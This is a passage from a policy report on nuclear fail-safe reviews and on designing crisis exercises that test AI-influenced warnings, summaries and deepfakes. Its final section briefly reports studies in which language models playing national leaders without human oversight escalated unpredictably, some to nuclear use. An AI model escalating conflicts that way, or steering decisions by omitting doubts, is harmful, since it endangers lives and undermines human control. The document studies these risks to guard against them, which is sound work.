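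Chinese specialists also argue that their country's policy of never using nuclear weapons first already lowers the risk. According to Zhu (2024), in *Nuclear Fail-Safe*, some scholars believe this policy allows China to store warheads apart from missiles, which would give its leaders more time in a crisis. In December 2024, Zhu dismissed claims that China was moving towards launching on warning as unsubstantiated, but the evidence has since changed. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026) summarises findings by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) that China has pursued launch-on-warning systems and begun to keep some missiles in silos at higher readiness. A policy of launching on warning would take away much of the leaders' extra time.

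Zhu wants China to hold regular reviews because safeguards don't work if crews skip them. In October 2025 an American delegation discussed the idea with NTI's Chinese partners and also met representatives of China's foreign ministry. There is no public sign that the government has ordered a review, and nothing is known about how it checks its safeguards.

### India and Pakistan

At a workshop in New Delhi in February 2025, Indian specialists made much the same argument as the Chinese. They told the Americans that India's no-first-use policy allowed it to keep forces on low alert and warheads separate from missiles, according to NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–India Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025). They agreed that independent reviews were generally valuable, but thought differences in technology between South Asia and the United States should determine how often India held them.

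The Americans replied that many weaknesses have nothing to do with doctrine. A tampered component or a broken code is dangerous whether or not a state plans to fire first. In March 2022, for example, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. India's posture has also changed. SIPRI estimated that India had no warheads regularly deployed on missiles in January 2025 but twelve a year later, including some on a submarine, which cannot store its warheads ashore while on patrol.

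Pakistan divides responsibility among several bodies. The Strategic Plans Division manages the risks to weapons, while scientists under the National Command Authority look after military nuclear material. NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–Pakistan Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026), which summarises a workshop held that May, also mentions an information system for responding quickly to an incident. Only a few people see the risks across the whole system from day to day. This is a good reason for a review, because neither organisation may be responsible for a fault that arises between the two.

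The participants suggested that a state could start with a small "modular" review of one technology and widen it later. They said it could also update part of an older review, such as the analysis of threats from AI in the American review of 2022–24, which may now be out of date. A modular review would be quicker and expose fewer secrets. However, reviewers who see only one module could miss failures that arise between modules, unless they follow its outputs into the rest of the system, as the participants recommended.

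### Russia, Israel and North Korea

No workshop has taken place in Russia, and there is no public account of a Russian fail-safe review. Igor Ivanov, a former foreign minister, signed a call for reviews in 2023, but he did so as a private individual, so his signature is little evidence of the government's view. Israel does not admit to having nuclear weapons, so it publishes nothing about how it keeps them safe.

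North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces calls for an automatic strike if an attack endangers its command system. This is nearly the opposite of fail-safe, because losing a leader or a communications link could trigger a launch. Outsiders do not know whether North Korea has any equipment that would launch the strike automatically.

### The international campaign

Sam Nunn first proposed that every nuclear-armed state conduct a review in March 2020, at the fiftieth anniversary of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain, known as the P5) and obliges them to pursue disarmament. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe* recounts that Nunn, Ivanov and others repeated the call at the Munich Security Conference in February 2023. With NTI's support, its European and Asian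 partners began holding the workshops in 2024.

The Stockholm Initiative, a group of states without nuclear weapons that promotes practical steps towards disarmament, then took up the idea. In a paper submitted to a meeting of NPT members in May 2025, the group urged the nuclear-weapon states to review their fail-safe mechanisms regularly and to discuss their safeguards with other countries. The endorsement was useful because many non-nuclear states distrust anything that might make nuclear weapons more acceptable.

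In February 2026, 75 senior figures signed the European Leadership Network's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026). They included a former commander of India's nuclear forces, a former head of Pakistan's army, a former chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff and the president of the Grandview Institution. The only signatory listed under Russia was an independent researcher. The 2023 statement had called on all nuclear-armed states to conduct reviews, but the new one asked them to strengthen their safeguards, a process that "could include" reviews. The milder wording may have made it easier for people from sceptical countries to sign.

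The signatories hoped that the P5 would issue a joint statement on fail-safe at the NPT's review conference that spring. Participants in the second Beijing workshop had discussed the same plan, according to NTI's *2025 China-U.S. Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026). They had in mind a statement as simple as the P5's January 2022 declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

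The conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed final document, the third such failure in a row. Its president withheld the draft because members could not agree on how to address Iran's nuclear programme and the American and Israeli war on Iran. The P5 do not appear to have issued the statement on fail-safe. The United States proposed talks on subjects that included risk reduction. In response, the head of disarmament at China's foreign ministry said China had no interest, and Russia's deputy foreign minister later said conditions for such a dialogue were lacking.

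The United Nations General Assembly has also adopted non-binding resolutions on military AI. Resolution 79/239 of December 2024 deals with the subject in general, and a 2025 resolution, which several nuclear-armed states opposed, deals with the risks of AI in nuclear command.

In July 2026, more than 200 Nobel laureates, scientists, religious leaders and others met in Rome and at the Vatican and adopted the Rome Declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026). They called for a treaty prohibiting the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, and for longer decision times, crisis communications and fail-safe reviews. The reviews would aim to make nuclear forces less vulnerable to "unauthorized control or manipulation by AI", as quoted by the European Leadership Network.

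A government that took this wording literally could make its review too narrow, looking for an AI system that seizes control of a weapon or deceives an operator but overlooking ordinary errors, such as a classifier mislabeling sunlight. The treaty would also be hard to write, since no state will admit that its own use of AI is reckless.

### Promises of human control

Governments have been readier to promise human control of nuclear weapons than to review it. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, trace how the wording of these promises changed:

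- **2022:** France, Britain and the United States told the NPT's members that they would keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use.
- **2023:** The United States put the same commitment into a draft declaration on military AI in February but removed it before the launch in November. Its talks with allies had suggested that the subject needed "much more discussion".
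- **September 2024:** The wording returned in a document from a summit on military AI in Seoul. More than 60 countries endorsed it, including Pakistan, France, Britain and the United States. China attended but did not endorse it.
- **November 2024:** Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons".

The first of these is broader than the last. The word "informing" extends it to the sensors, software and analysts that shape a leader's view, while the sentence Biden and Xi agreed on covers only the decision. The European Leadership Network also points out that the statement did not define how human control should work in practice.

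A government cannot know whether it is keeping any of these promises until someone traces where AI enters its warning and intelligence systems, as a fail-safe review would.

### Can a state really do this alone?

Supporters of reviews argue that they need no treaty, negotiation or verification. The United States has shown that this is true, and the reasoning is strong. A state that scraps missiles while its rival keeps them may end up weaker, so each side wants proof that the other is complying. Repairing a faulty warning system, however, makes both states safer whatever the rival does. The failures of diplomacy in 2026 strengthen the argument for starting with domestic reviews.

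Some of the repairs are hard for a state to make alone. If reviewers conclude that a leader needs more time to check a warning, the state could take its missiles off alert, but its generals may object that the rival's missiles are still ready to destroy them. Other faults involve more than one state. In 1995, for example, notice of a Norwegian rocket launch never reached the Russian radar crews. For this reason, the first American commission also proposed joint measures with Russia.

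In 2025, Pakistani participants argued that only bilateral or multilateral arrangements could make fail-safe measures credible, according to NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–Pakistan Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025). They have good reason to think so, because missiles from India could arrive within minutes. The American participants agreed that reviews cannot replace talks, but hoped that states that separately found the same weakness might then cooperate. For example, if several states' reviews revealed the danger of cyberattacks on nuclear systems, those states might agree not to carry them out.

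The campaign's slow progress suggests another limit. More than six years after Nunn's speech, only the United States has announced a review, although no treaty prevented other states from doing so. Both American reviews had sponsors in Congress who could put pressure on the Pentagon. Such pressure is harder to imagine in China or Russia, and British ministers do not discuss the subject with Parliament. Another government may have held a review in secret, in which case the campaign has achieved more than is publicly known.

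### Objections and replies

Pakistani participants saw a tension between secrecy and a process meant to find vulnerabilities. A report that gathers every known fault in one place would be a valuable target for spies, and a rival could exploit any findings the state shared. Supporters reply that each government can classify the whole review, staff it with its own retired officials and share nothing. They also recommend promising not to punish anyone for disclosing a fault. These measures reduce the danger but don't remove it. However, the faults exist even if nobody records them, and a spy may find them before the state does. For a state whose main fear is espionage, a modular review with a few numbered copies of the report seems a sensible start.

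Rivals cannot check that a review took place. This does no harm if a state only wants to find its own faults. But participants in the 2026 workshop with Pakistan also endorsed the claim that reviews can build confidence between states, and a rival has little reason to feel reassured by a review it knows nothing about.

In 2024 the Biden administration released nothing from the new review, although the 1992 report had been partly declassified. According to NTI's summary of the 2026 workshop, officials feared that if they published, other states would be expected to do the same and would be put off holding reviews. NTI thinks the secrecy was a missed opportunity. Participants in the Indian workshop found even the redacted 1992 report a useful starting point. As a compromise, a government could publish the review's charter, topics and completion date but keep the findings secret, though rivals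 would still have to take the quality of the review on trust.

**Reviews may lend nuclear arsenals legitimacy.** India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have nuclear weapons but are not among the five nuclear-weapon states the NPT recognises. Participants in the second Beijing workshop warned that approaches to such states would need careful handling to avoid implying equal status. They suggested informal contacts, led by whichever side had the better relationship with the country in question. Informal contacts address the diplomatic problem, but reviews could also lend legitimacy to the arsenals of the recognised five. French participants thought that openness about safety could help counter "anti-deterrence voices". Berghofer suggests that Britain include information about safety in a public campaign about the necessity of its deterrent. Governments could therefore use reviews to promote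 their arsenals, as critics say. This would be harder if independent reviewers could publish criticism as well as reassurance.

**Reviews may become a substitute for disarmament.** During the NPT conference, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF, 2026) argued that states must put their animosity aside and begin the urgent work of "denuclearisation". From that point of view, making an arsenal safer could become an excuse for keeping it. Berghofer, who supports reviews, says this fear is well documented and not unfounded. She replies that states should pursue both reviews and disarmament, and that while they have nuclear weapons they owe others an explanation of how they keep them safe. The Rome Declaration also combines reviews with a call to disarm.

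The American experience gives little support to either side. The first review took place while Washington and Moscow were agreeing to the deepest nuclear cuts in their history, and the second while both were modernising their forces. Relations between the two governments explain that difference far better than the reviews do. Refusing a review would be a poor way to bring disarmament closer, because the weapons would remain and their faults would go undiscovered.

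## How a crisis exercise with AI-influenced inputs is built

A fail-safe review can trace an AI system's output only as far as the officer or leader who receives it. A state has to run an exercise to learn what that person does with the output when there are only minutes to decide. The common exercise formats test quite different things.

### Four kinds of exercise

In a tabletop exercise, officials discuss what they would do in an invented crisis while an organiser feeds them pieces of scripted information, called injects. Tabletops are cheap and good at revealing problems, such as two ministries each thinking the other is in charge. In the Federation of American Scientists' *All the Kings Weapons* (2025), General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, recalls giving his staff scenarios that were not in their planning guidance so that they would learn to react to surprise. The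 format's main weakness is that it leaves out the time actions take. A player who says "I'd call Moscow" is treated as having already made the call.

A wargame has two or more sides, and each sees only part of what is happening. The organisers cannot script the opponent's moves, so a wargame can show how two careful governments misread each other. But nobody dies in a wargame, so players may take risks that a real leader would not.

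In a command-post exercise, military staffs work at their real posts with their real communications equipment, while the missiles and bombers take no part or only simulate their actions. This is the best way to find out whether a message arrives and how long it takes. Because the exercise usually follows a script, it reveals less about what leaders would choose.

In weapon-accident response drills, guards, firefighters, bomb-disposal teams and radiation specialists use a dummy weapon to practise responding to a crashed aircraft or overturned lorry carrying a warhead. These drills can reduce the harm from an accident, but they do nothing to stop a leader from acting on a false warning.

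An exercise on AI-influenced inputs needs something from each of the first three formats: a small group of decision-makers, information that only some participants have, and a clock that runs in real time.

### Ivy League and Proud Prophet

In March 1982 the Pentagon ran Ivy League 82, a five-day command-post exercise in which the United States fought a nuclear war with the Soviet Union. The scenario is still secret, but the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* collects the declassified papers and an account leaked to the *Wall Street Journal*. William Rogers, a former secretary of state, played the president, and Richard Helms, a former CIA director, played the vice president. According to the *Journal*, Rogers answered a Soviet chemical attack with tactical nuclear weapons. On the fourth day a Soviet strike killed him in the White House, and Helms ordered retaliation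 from an airborne command post.

The planners already wanted to find out how communications would work with critical links jammed and false messages in the system, according to a document that the National Security Archive published.

The exercise produced specific findings, but their effects are harder to show. The hotline to Moscow failed during play, according to the *Journal*, and Fred Iklé, the Pentagon's policy chief, concluded that the government should prepare in advance to use it. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1984 to add fax machines to the hotline, but Congress had separately asked for a study of better links in 1982, so Ivy League was at most one influence among several.

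The connection is closer with a directive that Reagan signed in September 1982 on keeping the government running in a nuclear war. It included a plan to disperse and hide possible successors to the president, which a companion exercise called Nine Lives had tested in March. Officials had begun developing that plan under Jimmy Carter, so the exercise probably helped refine it.

The finding most relevant to AI came from John McMahon, the CIA's executive director, who complained that unfiltered intelligence reports had "inundated" the person playing the president with material that did not deserve his attention. AI summaries are now an obvious remedy, which is a good reason to test them in an exercise. No public document shows what anyone did about the complaint at the time.

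Ivy League also seems to have missed a serious fault. A few days before the exercise began, officials briefed Reagan on the war plan, and their outline listed an option to spare certain cities. According to Frank Miller, a former Pentagon official, the military planners had defined "city" so that a strike using this option would still have obliterated them. Civilian officials had not known this, and nothing public suggests that the exercise revealed it. People can rehearse a plan perfectly while misunderstanding what it would do, and it takes a review of the plan to find the misunderstanding.

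The scenario probably taught players little about false warnings either. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's background paper *Exercise IVY LEAGUE 82* (1981) describes an international crisis that allowed 34 days of mobilisation. People who have watched a war approach for a month are likely to believe that an attack is real, and in the exercise's scenario it was. The American warning system had produced false alarms in 1979 and 1980, but the public accounts of the exercise mention no false alarms in the scenario.

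Supporters of wargaming make a larger claim for Proud Prophet, a Pentagon game held in mid-1983: that it moderated the Reagan administration's thinking and rhetoric. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, were among the lead players. The political scientist Paul Bracken writes that they followed the standard crisis policies and ended up in a major nuclear war, which killed half a billion people in the first exchanges, and he argues that this shock caused the change. This is possible, but the National Security Archive notes that most of the official report is still secret and that nobody knows whether Weinberger told Reagan about the game. Reagan had also disliked nuclear weapons for years before the game.

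Breaking Defense (2017) reported Brigadier General Bowen as saying that a lesson of Strategic Command's wargames was that a conventional war with a nuclear power was likely to turn nuclear sooner or later. That may be true, but only games in which the players were free to stop are good evidence about escalation. An exercise held to practise nuclear operations has to reach nuclear use somehow, because otherwise the crews could not practise them.

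### Why presidents seldom take part

Reagan did not play in Ivy League, but he visited the players on the first day and telephoned them on the last. In June 2021 Sharon Weiner, a professor at American University, told a Senate subcommittee that Carter was the only president who had accepted an invitation to take part in a nuclear drill. Pincus writes in *Can Congress Require the President to be More Involved in Nuclear Drills?* that the others had sent someone else. Weiner's statement needs a small qualification, because Reagan had gone through a simulated missile attack conference at the Pentagon in November 1981. Other presidents may have had similar private rehearsals.

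The House Armed Services Committee tried to make presidential participation compulsory. Exchange Monitor's *House NDAA Requires Presidential Participation in Nuke Command-and-Control Exercise* (2020) describes a first attempt. The committee's 2021 version would have required a president to join a large exercise in the first year of each term, though it allowed a waiver. The final law dropped that requirement, and The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, said it would be interesting to know why.

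The law that passed is the U.S. Code's *Participation in United States Strategic Command strategic deterrence exercises*, or 10 U.S.C. 499b. It covers the command's annual exercises in fiscal years 2022 to 2032:

- Two senior Pentagon officials, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the under secretary for policy, must join at least part of every exercise.
- The president's national security adviser is only "encouraged" to take part in even-numbered years, and the deputy adviser in odd-numbered years.
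- If the scenario involves a region that has its own American command, at least two of that command's most senior officers must take part.
- The president must receive a briefing on the exercise at least once every four years.

The law does not require the vice president or the secretary of defense to take part. Within 30 days of each exercise, the head of Strategic Command must report any deficiencies in NC3 or in how senior leaders make decisions. The secretary must send Congress an unedited copy of the report within 60 days of the exercise. The law does not require anyone to correct the deficiencies or test them again, and it does not mention AI.

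Leaders have several reasons to stay away from these exercises. The subject is unpleasant, and a White House aide wrote of Reagan's "personal distaste" for it. A leader who plays honestly also reveals how they might act in a real crisis, which a rival would want to know. Before Reagan took office, his advisers wondered whether he would retaliate on warning of a Soviet attack. If he had refused to do so in front of dozens of officers, the Soviet Union might have found out, since details of the Ivy League exercise reached a newspaper within weeks. Leaders may also fear looking foolish, or worry that a rival will take their presence as a sign of real preparations for war.

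Using a stand-in avoids these problems, but then the stand-in gets the practice instead of the person they replace. A short private drill with a handful of trusted staff and no record of the final choice would meet most of the objections.

### Designing the exercise

The designers should begin by choosing one decision to test, such as whether a state's leaders would ready nuclear missiles, or fire them, on an unconfirmed warning. An exercise that also covers evacuation, alliances and the power grid will reveal little about that decision.

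ISIS Malaysia's *Tabletop exercise on cyber crisis with Malaysia’s security sector* describes several problems with a crisis exercise. Officials and business representatives worked through an imagined four weeks of disinformation and cyberattacks in three phases. The organisers admitted afterwards that this had been too little time. Their situation reports conveyed the breadth of the attacks but left the players little room to adapt. The players also kept to their own agencies, even though the facilitators had told them they could coordinate. The organisers could not tell whether the agencies really lacked contact or the players only wanted to stay in role, which a short practice round might have settled.

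Next the designers write the true course of events, minute by minute, including what each sensor could physically detect. Only the organisers see this account. Without it, they have to improvise when a player asks a good question, and their answers may contradict each other.

The designers then write what the players see. For each event, they decide which channel carries the news, who receives it and what players will learn if they ask for more. Those extra answers need as much care as the injects, because players will soon stop checking if it never turns up anything useful.

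The designers can now add four AI-influenced inputs:

- a confident false alarm, to test for automation bias;
- a correct warning that the players have reason to distrust;
- a fabricated video of a foreign leader;
- an AI summary that leaves out a doubt in the original report.

The organisers randomly assign teams to play with or without AI tools. Both groups face the same events and deadlines. The teams without AI get their satellite warnings from an older rule-based program and their summary from a human analyst. Both groups receive the video, because a state cannot keep out fakes by banning AI from its own command posts.

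If the human summary keeps the doubt and the AI summary omits it, this comparison measures how much harm the omission does, but not how often a real AI tool would make it, which requires separate testing. A third group could receive the faulty summary under a human analyst's name to test whether people trust the same words more when they think a machine wrote them.

### A two-hour example

Each team has five players: a leader, a defence minister, a military chief, a warning officer and an intelligence adviser. The timing roughly follows American conditions. The Federation of American Scientists writes that radars could detect an intercontinental missile about ten minutes after launch.

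| Minute | What is really happening | What teams with AI see | What they can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Border clashes have gone on for three days. Neither side plans to use nuclear weapons. | A briefing on their roles, then a practice alarm | How each tool works |
| 15 | The rival's missile launchers are in their sheds. | An AI summary: "The launchers have left their base." | The original report, which adds that cloud hid half the base |
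| 35 | Sunlight reflects off high clouds. | A classifier reports five missiles with 97 percent confidence. The leader must decide by minute 46. | Radar, which shows an empty sky at minute 44 |
| 55 | The rival's leader has made no statement. | A video on the minister's private phone, in which the rival's leader authorises nuclear use | The hotline, which takes five minutes, or a technical examination, which takes 15 |
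| 75 | The rival fires two conventional missiles at a radar station. | The classifier reports two missiles with 68 percent confidence. | A second radar, which confirms them at minute 79, four minutes before impact |
| 90 | Play ends. | A debrief until minute 120 | The true course of events |

At minutes 35 and 75, the teams without AI see the same hot spots marked "possible launch", with no confidence score.

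The summary at minute 15 makes the false alarm at minute 35 easier to believe. A good team holds its fire until the radar report arrives. Meanwhile, it might take easily reversed precautions, such as moving the leader to a shelter. A sharp warning officer would ask how often the classifier's past alarms have been real, and the organisers should be ready to answer that there have been two, both false.

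The hotline is less useful than it looks for checking the video, because a government about to attack would also deny that it was. While specialists examine the video, a team does better using the call to say what it has seen and what it is not going to do.

The attack at minute 75 is real, but small and conventional. The right response is to get the radar station's crew into shelter and inform the leader, without involving the nuclear forces. The organisers can therefore penalise a team for missing an attack without rewarding it for a nuclear launch. The false alarm comes first in this version so that the players have a reason to distrust the classifier. If half the sessions reversed the order, the organisers could see how much of the distrust came from the earlier false alarm.

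### Recording, debriefing and retesting

Two observers watch each team and separately record the same four things:

- **Time:** how long the team takes to decide after each inject, and how much of the available time it uses.
- **Checks:** which independent sources the team consults before it acts. Asking the same AI tool again does not count.
- **Overrides:** each AI output that the team rejects, marked afterwards as a right or wrong rejection.
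- **Escalation:** the highest step the team reaches on a fixed ladder, from no change through dispersing missiles and readying them to launching them.

The organisers must decide before the first session what counts as escalation. In this example, a team escalates if it readies or launches nuclear missiles in response to the false alarm. If the organisers choose the definition after seeing the results, they can pick one that gives the answer they wanted.

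It also helps to pause the exercise at minute 40 and have each player privately write down the chance that the attack is real. Four players may have serious doubts that none of them mentions once the leader has spoken.

The debrief should start with each player writing down what they believed and why, before the organisers reveal the truth. Once people know that an alarm was false, they tend to remember having doubted it. The organisers should also promise not to judge individuals, because players are then more likely to admit, for example, that they never opened the original report. The Joint Staff called Ivy League a "no fault exercise" and concentrated on plans and procedures.

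The organisers then turn their findings into specific changes, each with a deadline and a named official responsible for it. For example, if 14 of 20 teams never asked for the report behind the AI summary, the organisers could recommend that the software display the uncertainties stated in the report beside each claim in the summary. This would be more useful than recommending that advisers read more carefully, which would achieve little.

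After that date, the organisers run the exercise again with a new story that contains the same kind of omission. They use new players because the original ones would probably remember the trick and pass. If the new players also miss the doubt, the change has failed and the official has to try something else.

### How many teams are enough

Suppose that 30 percent of teams without AI would escalate on the false alarm, compared with 60 percent of teams with AI. With 20 teams in each group, the organisers should expect about 6 to escalate without AI and 12 with it. Even if AI made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time, just above the usual 5 percent cut-off for statistical significance. Actual results would vary around 6 and 12, so the exercise would detect the difference only about half the time.

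The organisers would need about 42 teams in each group, or 420 players in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this effect. If AI raised the share of teams escalating from 30 percent to only 40 percent, they would need about 356 teams in each group. Counting players separately would not help, because five people who argue in one room and reach one decision provide one result.

Small exercises can also overstate the difference between groups. With 20 teams in each group, the gap usually has to reach seven teams, or 35 percentage points, to be statistically significant. If the true difference is 30 points, most exercises that detect it will therefore overstate it. Even if all 20 teams with AI rejected the false alarm, the true share of such teams that would accept it could still be as high as 14 percent.

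Timings and counts of checks carry more information than yes-or-no results, so they can reveal a difference with fewer teams. Some faults can be found without statistics, such as when one well-prepared team believes the video because nobody knows whom to call about a suspected fake.

### Exercises with senior officials

A government cannot run a controlled experiment on its cabinet because it has only one. Exercises for senior people can instead use "The Day After", a format that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the early 1990s for exercises on nuclear proliferation. In the usual version, players deal with a crisis and then with a later, worse stage of it. They then return to the present and discuss what preparation would have helped.

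*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three such exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND's European branch developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet. In the first turn, criminals were using FlowGPT, an invented AI model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the officials could put pressure on its developer. They lost that option in the second turn, when they faced an equally capable model with few safeguards that anyone could download and run.

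The officials lost time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had agreed in advance what would count as one. They also had no independent way to judge how dangerous the model was, so they depended on what its developer chose to tell them. They wanted agreed thresholds, technical experts of their own and a prior assessment of how exposed important systems were to attack.

The two-turn design would suit a nuclear exercise. The false warning could come first from the state's own classifier, which its officers can switch off, and then from an ally whose software they have never seen. But the three discussions were about cyberattacks and had no comparison group. They are evidence of gaps that officials noticed in their own preparations, not of how those officials would react to a warning of nuclear attack.

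The European Leadership Network proposed a different tool in April 2025, as a sequel to the guardrails framework by Bianco and Paul. It is a "digital twin", a computer model that takes in fresh data about the thing it represents, in this case a state's system for nuclear decisions. The proposed tool would have five parts:

- a feed of intelligence and other data to model a developing crisis;
- tests of how NC3 would stand up to cyberattacks and false information;
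- analysis of how leaders reach decisions, including their biases;
- scenarios for training leaders and revising policy;
- safeguards against misuse.

Between October 2024 and February 2025, specialists tested a basic prototype that covered cyberattacks, AI and deepfakes. The network calls the findings preliminary. It suggests that a full version could replay the Soviet false alarm of 1983 or the Norwegian rocket incident of 1995 with one fact changed, and that states could use that version in fail-safe reviews.

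Simulations are appealing partly because they can run thousands of times, while an exercise with even 40 teams is a major undertaking. But the network's brief explains that there have been too few nuclear crises, and scholars disagree too much about them, for ordinary risk analysis. A model of how leaders behave would need the same missing evidence, and if its assumptions were wrong, every run would repeat them. The network also warns that a state could feed the tool biased assumptions about a rival and use the results to justify striking first. It suggests international oversight, and running the tool offline to protect it from tampering.

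The tool would be more trustworthy if people made the decisions. The software could deliver the injects, keep time and record every check, which would make it cheaper to run enough teams for a proper comparison.

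## What exercises and experiments with AI have found

In some studies of AI in crises, people make the decisions while an AI system advises them or forms part of the situation. In others, AI models play the leaders. Studies of people are the better guide to designing a national exercise, because such an exercise tests people. The studies with AI models as leaders have produced most of the headlines, including reports that the models used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises.

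### How readily people follow an AI adviser

In 2003, American Patriot missiles killed three friendly airmen in two accidents. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents to a chain of human and machine failures. An automated aid made an error, and standard practice favoured leaving the system on its automatic settings.

Their own experiment measured automation bias in a similar but much simpler task. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds, an adviser, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. They read either that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, or that it was still going through them.

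Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice, which understates how persuasive the advice was. The experimenters made the advice right or wrong at random, with equal odds, so it would have agreed with a participant's first answer about half the time. In those rounds, participants had no reason to change. If they switched only when the adviser disagreed, they did so in about 46 percent of disagreements.

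Participants followed a human analyst more often than an algorithm when both had been fully tested, but followed the algorithm more often when testing was unfinished. Command post staff might therefore defer more to a tool that is still being tested than to a trainee with the same record.

Reliance on the AI adviser also varied with participants' scores on Horowitz and Kahn's index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience. With other factors held constant, participants at the bottom of the index switched 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

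If soldiers follow the same pattern, a one-day course on AI could make a warning officer more likely to trust AI too much. But the experiment compared people who already differed in how much they knew, and probably in other ways, rather than training anyone. The estimate for the top of the index also depends on few participants, since most scored far below the maximum.

Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of the general public by noting that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft. That reasoning is sound for aircraft, but an officer assessing a missile warning has years of training, several sources to consult and far more to lose. Earlier research suggests that people become warier of algorithms as the stakes rise and rely on them more as time runs short. A nuclear warning combines very high stakes with very little time, and the experiment cannot show which effect would be larger.

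### Players whose rival uses AI

Leaders' beliefs about an opponent's AI could also affect a crisis. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, tested this in early 2023 with 29 players who each had at least ten years of national security experience. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the two games, in which the players governed Green, a nuclear-armed state whose ally had a maritime dispute with Purple, another nuclear-armed state. CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups and gave them the same briefings, except that only one group knew how extensively Purple used AI.

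The organisers had scripted Purple to escalate from a standoff to limited missile strikes, and then to conventional attacks on targets including Green's early-warning radars and satellites. The players chose their responses from fixed menus and rated the risk that each response would lead to nuclear use.

The groups did not differ significantly in overall strategy, in which parts of Purple's military network they attacked, or in their ratings of nuclear risk. In the last round, however, players who did not know how Purple used AI chose stronger conventional attacks than those who did. There was a hint of the same pattern in the first round, when players who knew about Purple's AI picked the mildest signals ten times, compared with four times in the other group, which preferred moderate pressure to probe what Purple could do.

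The games cannot show whether AI is inherently escalatory, because Purple had AI in both groups. CSIS nonetheless takes the lack of difference in strategy between the groups as evidence that it is not. A proper test would need a third group facing a rival without AI, which CSIS suggests for future work.

The groups were also too small to rule out an effect. Each had about 15 players, who discussed the crisis together, so their choices were not independent. The one significant difference could also be due to chance. CSIS reports at least six comparisons, and six independent comparisons would produce at least one "significant" result about a quarter of the time even if the briefing made no difference.

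The players' conversations may be more useful than the statistics. Some worried that Purple's AI would mistake extra surveillance flights for preparations to attack. Others pointed out that cutting Purple's communications would leave its AI with old data, so it might give Purple's leaders worse advice. Organisers of a national exercise could build either problem into a scenario.

### A leader with fifteen minutes

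Knowing how people decide without AI helps in assessing how AI affects a leader's judgment. Princeton SGS's *The Nuclear Biscuit*, named after the card that carries the president's codes, describes a virtual-reality simulation of an American president facing a missile warning. Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg built it with Sharon Weiner, who told the Senate in 2021 how rarely presidents join nuclear drills. The person in the headset has about 15 minutes to decide whether to launch land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them.

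Weiner and Kütt ran the simulation with Princeton students and Washington policy professionals between September and December 2021, in one experiment and two sets of controlled observations. According to Princeton SGS, the results cast doubt on whether any president would weigh the options as rationally as American nuclear policy assumes. Weiner and Kütt have since published transcripts of the sessions and follow-up interviews in *Nuclear Biscuit* (2025) so others can check that conclusion.

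The study suggests that AI advice would reach someone who may already be struggling to think clearly, so an exercise that compares AI-assisted teams with an ideal decision-maker would set the wrong standard. However, the participants were students in headsets rather than presidents, and the study did not test AI. Poor reasoning also might not lead to a launch, because a confused leader may freeze instead.

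Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* (August 2025) describes survey experiments in which Weiner gave some people only a list of nuclear strikes and gave others the same list with an explicit option not to launch. More people declined to launch when the list included that option. Anyone in the first group could have refused every strike, but many apparently didn't think of it.

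Adding a strike option can have the opposite effect. The psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues, including Daniel Post, a former nuclear strike adviser at Strategic Command, asked Americans about bombing Iran to save American troops. People could choose to do nothing or to launch a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. More of them chose that strike when the options also included one that would kill two million. Marketers call it the decoy effect when a bad option makes a slightly better one look attractive.

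These were surveys of ordinary Americans, and the work by Slovic and Post was still under review at a journal when the article appeared. Advisers who know the war plans might be less suggestible. The finding still matters for AI because planning software could draft the list that a leader sees and sway the decision by what it includes or omits, without stating anything false. A human staff could do the same, so an exercise should test both.

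### When models play the leaders

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five off-the-shelf language models make decisions in a simulated conflict without human oversight. *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), a Stanford HAI policy brief on the work, reports that the researchers scored each action by how much it escalated the conflict and found that all five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases using nuclear weapons.

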